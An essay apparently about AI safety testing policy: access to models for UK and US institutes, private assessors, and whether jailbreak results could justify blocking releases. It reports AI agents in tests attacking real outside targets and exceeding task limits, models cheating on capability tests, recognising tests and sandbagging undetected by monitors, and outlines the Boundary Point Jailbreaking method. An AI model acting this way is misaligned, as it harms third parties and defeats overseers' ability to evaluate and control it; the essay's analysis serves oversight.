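On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

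The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra seems inconsistent with that claim, unless American testers had finished with the model first.

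Asking the companies to let American officials test first may affect AISI almost as much as asking them to shut it out. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to sell it from 1 April. If American officials take the 30 days requested in the June executive order, AISI gets the model on 31 March, a day before the launch. It could still test the model after that, but customers would already be using a model with any weakness it found.

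On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with their own government, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Butcher (2026) called this "a big win for the UK" in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters.

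Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a 17-day interruption, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models, because the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's story.

It is unclear whether AISI ever tested Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol. As of 26 October, its website listed no evaluation devoted to either model. A 23 October post by AISI (2026) compares Mythos 5 with newer Claude models, so the institute evidently had access to some of them. It may not have needed the developer's help for this, since anyone with an account can test a model that is already on sale. AISI does need a developer's help to test a model before launch or to get a version without the usual safeguards.

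Supporters and critics of voluntary testing had mostly argued about whether developers would keep cooperating after unfavorable test results. In September the developers' own government interrupted that cooperation with only a request. A company whose best models had gone offline in June had obvious reasons to agree.

A British law requiring access would have given the companies a reason to refuse the White House, since they could have said they had to obey the law in a country where they do business. The law would not have helped if Washington had turned its request into an export ban, because a developer facing contradictory orders from two governments would probably obey the American one and stop selling the model in Britain.

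### The incident in AISI's own test

An incident during testing had recently given developers a possible reason to be wary of AISI. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a testing system. AI agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet, some since 25 July. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert.

A week later it published AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A person outside AISI blocked the most serious attempt. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it wrote that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

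AISI openly acknowledged its part in this. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going out of bounds. Nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

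The institute contacted the people and organisations affected, began checking its past tests for similar behaviour, and planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It promised tighter network controls and monitoring that could stop an agent during a run. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it also cut off all its users' access to the models involved and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

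Outside experts disagreed about how badly AISI had behaved. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and said AISI was right to disclose what happened. But he thought it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, was blunter, saying, "You just don't test without monitoring."

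Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after AISI's report, so the two may be connected. The company might have worried about AISI's security or resented a report in which its model came off worst, but neither explanation fits the rest of the evidence very well. The report also named OpenAI's model, yet OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release and turn off the cyber classifiers again. AISI ran those tests in a fully simulated setting, so no agent could reach a real target.

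Anthropic was also in no position to criticise AISI over containment. The company's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic did not find one of these, from January, until August, whereas AISI caught its own incident within about three days. The two organisations analysed AISI's incident separately and published their results together in October, which suggests that they were still on reasonable terms.

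The White House's wish to test first explains the lost access better than the incident does, though the incident may have made it easier for American officials to argue that foreign testers should wait.

### Developers outside both institutes

A developer can also never offer early access, and no public list shows which companies do this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have announced arrangements with both institutes, and xAI has announced one with CAISI. Meta was not in CAISI's May announcement, and AISI had not announced a partnership with it in any post up to late October. That makes Meta the most prominent American developer with no announced arrangement, though it may share models privately. An agreement doesn't prove that a developer gave early access, as the case of Mythos 5.1 showed.

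The leading Chinese developers are missing from these announcements too. The institutes can test their open models, but only after release. AISI found in July that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For now, the institutes have usually seen similar abilities in an American model before a Chinese developer publishes them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the gap has narrowed from six to ten months through most of 2025, and tests of American models reveal little about the safeguards on Chinese ones.

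### CAISI stops publishing

Days after Trump signed the executive order in June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Citing several people familiar with the matter, Hsiao (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the instruction covered reports on what leading models can do.

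In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In a letter that month, senators asked more broadly what standards the administration used when it limited access to a model (U.S. Senate, 2026). They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days and said that clear public rules would strengthen national security.

In April the government hired a director for CAISI and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has since also been its acting director, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

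Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared officials might change or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI could get more money and run more tests while the public learns less about them.

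Outsiders would have trouble noticing if the White House altered a finding, though nobody has produced evidence that it has. When an agency publishes its methods and results, other researchers can repeat the test, and a suspiciously mild conclusion will stand out. Without publication, the main protection is that staff might complain, and they have just watched one director lose the job within days.

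Institutes are justified in leaving out details to protect attack methods and developers' secrets, but this is a much weaker reason to publish nothing. AISI has published cyber results for several named models without including instructions for an attack.

Some publication has continued. In July AISI posted a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at cyber tasks. NIST also published a draft in November on measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Neither publication is likely to embarrass an American company. If this pattern continues, American businesses will be able to read their government's view of Chinese models but not of the American models that most of them use.

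The secrecy extends beyond CAISI to the White House, which agreed in September to produce documents about its unpublished testing framework after the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for them. It then declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the June order against Anthropic may begin a wider turn towards treating AI development as a security matter. Governments rarely publish much about weapons tests, and they may come to publish as little about AI evaluations.

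### Results with and without names

AISI publishes far more, but it has often left out the models' names. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that, at an early stage of its work, AISI had published only two detailed evaluations of named models. It had also reported on 22 anonymised models, which had faced 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. Those attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model was vulnerable.

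A minister can use figures like these to judge whether the industry as a whole has a problem, but they are almost no help to a hospital choosing between two products. They also put little pressure on any one developer, because each can assume, or let its customers assume, that the worst results belong to another.

Anonymity makes cooperation easier because a company that is unsure how its model will perform risks less by sharing it. AISI has nevertheless named more models in 2026, even when the results were unflattering. On 28 September it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which reports that the model attacked targets outside the limits of its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

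AISI published this while the White House was still asking OpenAI to withhold its newer models. An institute anxious to regain access might have waited, so the timing is good evidence that AISI was still willing to criticise a developer publicly. It is too early to say how the criticism affected AISI. If OpenAI kept giving AISI the same unusual access to its models after October, the argument that institutes can speak freely without legal protection would be much stronger.

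AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but published the results 25 days afterward. OpenAI may have known the results on launch day, but the first businesses to get the model could not have read them.

### How publicity can change a decision

A published finding has no legal force, but it can make a release more expensive for the developer. After reading AISI's post, a company deciding whether to let GPT-6 Astra run unattended on its network might choose an older model or give the new one fewer permissions. If enough customers did this, OpenAI would lose money until it fixed the behaviour, and its sales staff might press for the fix.

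Investors can apply pressure earlier. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to warn buyers about serious risks to its business. Once a government institute has published a finding about the company's main product, the company's lawyers will find it hard to leave that finding out of the warnings. Anthropic was preparing to go public in 2026, so it had good reason to care what official testers wrote about its models.

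Journalists and other experts can use the test results to check a company's claims about itself. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama". *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says that governments thought they needed independent verification. AISI's results supported Anthropic's account, but the same tests could have shown that the company was exaggerating.

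Disclosure gives legislators the information they need to ask questions. On 30 July Anthropic described three of the four incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. On 10 August members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to the company, asking it to release its logs and explain when each incident began and when the company found out.

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. In another letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called the reply "insufficient". He wrote that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions, including how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. Such letters can embarrass a company, but Congress needs a subpoena to compel it to answer.

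Public alarm can still lead to new rules. On 9 October, after a summer of disclosures about security incidents involving AI models, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report such incidents. AISI's report was one of those disclosures, but the ones from OpenAI and Anthropic probably mattered more.

### When publicity fails

Publishing findings works best when customers are the people in danger. If a model leaks its users' passwords, they will read the report and leave. If it helps somebody make a weapon, the likely victims are strangers, and most customers have no reason to switch. A few might choose the product because of the finding. Pinsent Masons noted that after AISI's incident, some commentators wondered whether it was a stunt to show how powerful the models were.

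Customers also need something better to switch to. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a buyer who leaves one developer over a jailbreak will probably end up with a model that has a different one. Publicity would work better if AISI named each model and reported how long it took to jailbreak. A buyer could then choose a model that took 40 hours over one that took ten minutes.

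Sometimes the tester can't publish until the developer has acted. Suppose AISI finds a universal jailbreak a week before a launch, and the developer decides to go ahead. Publishing the method would help attackers. Publishing only that a jailbreak exists would warn customers, but attackers would also learn that the search is worth their time. AISI would probably keep quiet until the patch was ready, so there would be little publicity while the risk was greatest. A power to block the release would be most useful in this situation.

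Publicity also puts little pressure on a company over models it uses only internally, since those models have no customers to lose. A tester that relies on consent must also consider that publishing may end its access to later models. If an unflattering report loses a developer a £50 million contract, the developer's easiest way to avoid another such report is to stop submitting models.

The right to publish is much more useful to a tester that also has a right of access. In practice, CAISI currently has neither right. AISI can publish a good deal within its agreements with developers, but the developers could decline to renew them.

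### What private assessors negotiated

Anthropic and OpenAI gave some private organisations unusually generous terms in the autumn. METR's arrangement for Mythos 5.1 is an example of the terms these replaced. According to METR (2026), it was not paid for the evaluation and had ten business days to run its own tests on the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text.

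To its credit, METR disclosed all this at the top of its summary. But a reader can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed, and METR could not check most of the benchmark scores in ten days. Short deadlines and limited access make testers more likely to miss a danger. They can also cause false alarms when testers have to guess at things the developer could have explained.

On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees would get access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto their reports. Its other outside evaluators would have less access and more limited rights to publish.

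OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. Using four groups makes it harder for one mistaken or overly friendly assessor to mislead everyone. METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger in another respect, because people with a general view of a company can notice problems that nobody thought to include in the scope.

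The effect of a right to redact depends on who decides what is confidential. A report can omit the instructions for a jailbreak without any loss to the public, but omitting how many days the jailbreak kept working could hide the report's most important fact. Delaying publication by two weeks to finish a patch is reasonable, but a two-week delay that ends just after a launch makes the report much less useful.

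Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems before the reviewers write anything. Anthropic found the fourth of its incidents while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed that incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

These assessors now seem to have more freedom to publish than CAISI does, and METR probably sees more of Anthropic's daily work than AISI ever has. They can't replace the institutes completely, because some tests for weapons need classified knowledge and a nonprofit's warning may reach a minister more slowly than one from a government office.

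Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes METR's position sound more secure than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic could end METR's access after a damaging report, and METR would have no regulator to appeal to. A contract could reduce this risk fairly easily by guaranteeing access for, say, two years and letting the assessors publish the reasons if the company ended it early, so that a developer could not remove its critics without the public knowing.

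## Whether the tests can support a decision to block

Even a regulator with full access to a model would need a test result strong enough to justify blocking its release. Today's tests can sometimes provide one, because a tester who breaks a model's safeguards has proved that they can be broken. The tests are much worse at showing that a model is safe, so they are a better basis for blocking a few models than for licensing every release.

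### Every system fails, but some hold out longer

UK AISI's main comparison of safeguards across models is still its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The institute's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes no second edition up to late October 2026. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the jailbroken models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as they would have without safeguards.

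The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured how long its experts took to find a universal attack that made a model comply with most of the biological requests its developer had trained it to refuse. They needed only 10 minutes for one model, using an attack that was already public. Another model, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

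The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between generations of models, but two models are weak evidence for such a broad claim. AISI did not name the models. If they came from different companies, part of the gap may reflect differences in spending on safeguards rather than improvement across the industry.

Companies differ widely in how well their models resist attack. Davies said his team might need about 30 minutes to break one provider's latest model and about five hours to break another's. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. It attributed most of the variation to how much effort companies made and which products they chose to defend most strongly. In a public contest, differences in models' general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in their resistance to attack.

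Anyone can easily strip out the refusals of a model with published weights and switch off any classifiers, so a regulator would learn little from testing its safeguards. A decision to block such a model would have to depend on what the model can do.

Davies called the time needed for a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". AISI timed how long it took to get a model to start complying, and did not check whether its answers were correct or whether a novice could use them. A model that can be jailbroken in ten minutes but gets the chemistry wrong may be less dangerous than one that takes all day to jailbreak and gives correct answers.

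The evidence from 2026 does not show a clear trend. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in April AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe research in which one of them combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Patching one jailbreak achieves very little when there are hundreds.

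Claude Fable 5 seems to have been more resistant. Within a few hours, AISI's testers could get it to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack but could not reliably make it complete a long one. Anthropic published these results in the model's system card, with AISI's warning that the times were not comparable with those for other models.

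### A pass mark nobody has agreed

The simplest rule would be to block any model that can be jailbroken. Based on AISI's evidence, this rule would have blocked every model the institute had tested by the end of 2025. Better engineering may not change that. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

The rule would also punish companies for giving AISI more time to test. A developer that gave it three months would probably learn of a jailbreak and lose its launch date, while one that allowed three days might pass.

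A workable rule therefore has to distinguish bad jailbreaks from tolerable ones, and no government or industry body has published an agreed standard for doing so. Suppose a law required safeguards to withstand 40 hours of expert attack. The developer could reasonably ask which experts, with what access, and on which requests. A tester who can see the classifiers' scores will get past the safeguards much sooner than one who sees only refusals.

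Success rates have a similar problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once, though other safeguards might still stop the answer.

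OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a more useful measure, in which the attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and the model passes only if it resists all of them. A legal threshold could take this form, though someone would still have to choose the number of attempts.

Companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but define them differently. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, although it was the strongest cyber model the company had evaluated. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level, which has a different definition from Anthropic's tiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds "can be challenging".

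Even a company applying its own threshold can struggle to tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which concerns help with making new kinds of weapon. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". If that threshold had been written into law, a regulator would have had to make the same difficult judgment to decide whether the model could launch.

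### Scoring a jailbreak

The severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with other companies after the dispute over Fable 5 has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gained | Other public tools can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
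| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Anthropic adds up the scores to give a level from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gained gets level 0, however easy it is to use. Assessors can raise the final level, for example because no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

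Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5 going offline would probably be at level 0 on Anthropic's scale, since weaker models could produce everything it produced. That rating is convenient for Anthropic, which proposed the scale three weeks after its best product went offline. But the criterion is sensible, because a government gains little by suppressing help that an attacker can get elsewhere.

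The comparison with existing tools creates a loophole. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before that date would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models a week apart, and the same jailbreak works on both. The jailbreak scores high against the earlier model but low against the later one, because attackers can already use the earlier one. If the regulator doesn't act within that week, each company can argue that its model should stay on sale because the other's is available. The regulator could avoid this by assessing all the affected models together and comparing them with the tools that existed before any of them were released.

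*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, proposes a rival scale. Its criteria overlap with Anthropic's, but it adds depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long task done by an agent. This seems an improvement for cyber-attacks. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 was fairly good at getting single answers and poor at long tasks, and a score that ignored the difference would overstate or understate its danger.

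CNAS also wants the government's response to depend on the score. The possible responses, from mildest to most severe, are a patch, wider changes to the safeguards, limiting access to people with verified identities, and ending public access. Anthropic's scale was designed to help developers decide how quickly to respond, and does not include a level at which a government should block a model.

Whoever scores the tests could also decide the outcome. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, so a flaw that one company puts in its top severity level might get a very low rating at another. They want public criteria and an independent body to apply them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

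Anthropic has begun to use the new vocabulary. In September it wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" in Fable 5.1. Its example of such a jailbreak was one that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that offers a lot of help. A universal jailbreak that took a month to find might not qualify. Anthropic also reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, but a reader who saw only the summary could easily assume that the company had ruled out more than it had.

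### What 1,000 hours without a jailbreak would show

Suppose experts attack a model for 1,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. Suppose also that such discoveries come at random at a constant average rate. If the true rate were 3 per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no more than about 3 per 1,000 hours.

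Once the model is on sale, users who spend a total of 10,000 hours attacking it, such as 10,000 people trying for an hour each, could find up to about 30 universal jailbreaks. That is an upper limit, and they might find none. To lower the limit to one, the testers would need 30,000 hours of testing without finding one, which would take ten experts 75 weeks at 40 hours a week each.

The calculation wrongly treats every hour of attack as equally productive. If an ordinary user is a tenth as productive as an expert, 10,000 user hours are equivalent to 1,000 expert hours, and the limit falls from 30 to 3. But a few attackers may be better than the testers, and just one of them could cause trouble by posting a method online. Whether anyone finds a method may therefore matter more than how many people find one independently.

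Fable 5's launch shows how much test results depend on the attackers and their tools. The bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours, but most attempts were on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards. Participants could not automate their attacks heavily or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions. AISI, with its own methods and access to the final safeguards, made progress within hours.

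The rate of discovery can also jump when someone invents a better method. By January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on a new version of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS. By the arithmetic above, the upper limit on the rate was fewer than two discoveries per 1,000 hours. The next month, AISI published a new method of finding jailbreaks, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

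In this method, the attacker starts with dangerous requests that the system always blocks, then randomly distorts their text until some get through. The attacker uses the share that gets through as a score, adjusts the wording of the attack to raise it, removes some of the distortion, and repeats the process until the undistorted requests get through. Nobody could have accounted for this method by counting the hours earlier testers had spent on older ones. But when Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about five days trying it on safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, it found no universal jailbreak.

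Account bans, however, make attacks harder. At a rate of 3 discoveries per 1,000 hours, finding one takes about 330 hours on average. If the developer banned each account after two hours of attacks, the attacker would need more than 160 accounts. Boundary Point Jailbreaking should be especially easy to notice because it involves sending many requests that the system blocks. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more when it flags a user as high-risk. But an attacker can carry what he learns from one account to the next.

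### When the test differs from the product

Short tests are especially likely to miss weaknesses in good safeguards. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". If that was right, a two-day test would probably have found no universal jailbreak, even if a three-week test would have found several. AISI described its results as interim, from a "compressed testing window", and was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale. A regulator that had to decide that day would have had evidence that the attack had partly succeeded, but no way of knowing how much further it would get.

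Developers also change safeguards after testers have examined them. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's defences several times after AISI broke them with a jailbreak. AISI couldn't check the final version because the version it received had a configuration problem. The updates may have worked, but a regulator that had blocked GPT-5.5 until OpenAI fixed the jailbreak would not have known when to lift the block.

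A law could require developers to give testers the exact version they plan to sell and to report later changes that weaken its safeguards. It shouldn't forbid changes to the safeguards, because developers need to patch them quickly. OpenAI already reruns old jailbreaks against new models, and a regulator could require the same check after every important update. This would catch old weaknesses that reappeared, but not new ones.

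Sometimes an attack works without breaking any rule that the test checks. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible jailbreaks. In ten of them, the testers split an attack into requests that looked defensive or educational, all of which Anthropic's policy allowed. Four of those ten sessions produced a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps each time. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as much alone. If so, Fable 5.1 added nothing, but a regulator would want to see the weaker models tested alone before accepting that explanation.

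Models can also recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic reported "significant" rates of this in Mythos 5, which did not always say when it suspected a test. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to do badly on tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. There is much less evidence of models doing this unprompted, and AISI had found none by December 2025. Still, OpenAI warned in Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

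Hiding the test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed test environment and took precautions to disguise it. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

A model that holds back during a test will look less capable than it is. Cheating can make a model look more capable, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. If a model finds a file containing the answer, it may get full marks without having shown that it can break into anything. Testers can catch much of this by reading the records of each run, but they may not have time to do so before a launch.

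These problems matter less for a jailbreak that testers have found. If a model has written a working attack, whether it detected the test doesn't matter, provided the attack also works on the version customers will use. A test that finds nothing is much more vulnerable to these problems, because the model may have behaved differently when it detected the test, the testers may have run out of time, or the developer may since have changed the product.

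### How much evidence a block needs

Regulators in other fields also decide without certainty. A medicines regulator may approve a drug after a trial in which none of the 3,000 patients who took it had liver failure, even though, by the same arithmetic as for the jailbreaks, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The regulator can then watch for cases and withdraw the drug if too many appear.

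The comparison with drug trials shows that uncertainty alone is not a good reason to deny governments a power to block. But attackers study the results of AI tests and look for ways round them, so a test that finds no serious danger loses its value faster than a drug trial that finds none. Drug makers also have to show that a new drug is safe enough. Few AI developers could meet the same burden with present tests, particularly now that the leading models are too capable for developers to argue that they are unable to help with cyber-attacks. If the government instead has to show that a model is too dangerous, the tests are good enough in some cases.

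Evidence of two things should be enough to delay a launch for a few weeks. The first is that the model, with its refusals removed, gives an attacker substantially more help with a catastrophic crime than anything already available. NIST's draft on measuring uplift may help standardise how testers measure this. The second is that an attacker could realistically get that help from the version about to be released. A jailbreak would be strong evidence of this if it worked through a whole attack and experts found it in a few days without inside information, but not if it produced only one alarming answer in a thousand attempts.

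A second team should then try to reproduce the result. In the earlier example, the test flagged 4 dangerous models and about 10 safe ones, so only about 30% of the flagged models were dangerous. If a second test were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 3 dangerous models and 1 safe one would fail both. More than three-quarters of the blocked models would then be dangerous, although the second test would miss another dangerous one. Two teams using the same methods would make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

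The evidence also has to concern the harm the government wants to prevent. AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them. It drew no strong conclusion about industrial control systems, where the model had made little progress in a simulation. These findings might have justified restricting the model to protect small businesses, but not to protect power stations.

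The longer a block lasts, the more evidence it should require, because the losses it causes grow and the testers have more time to investigate. After 30 days, the regulator should have to show that the weakness still exists in the developer's latest version. Releasing a model's weights deserves the most caution because nobody can reverse it, and a government could reasonably delay such a release on capability results alone. If a model stays on the developer's servers and the test results are uncertain, the regulator can allow its sale and keep testing it, as long as it can act quickly if the next test goes badly.
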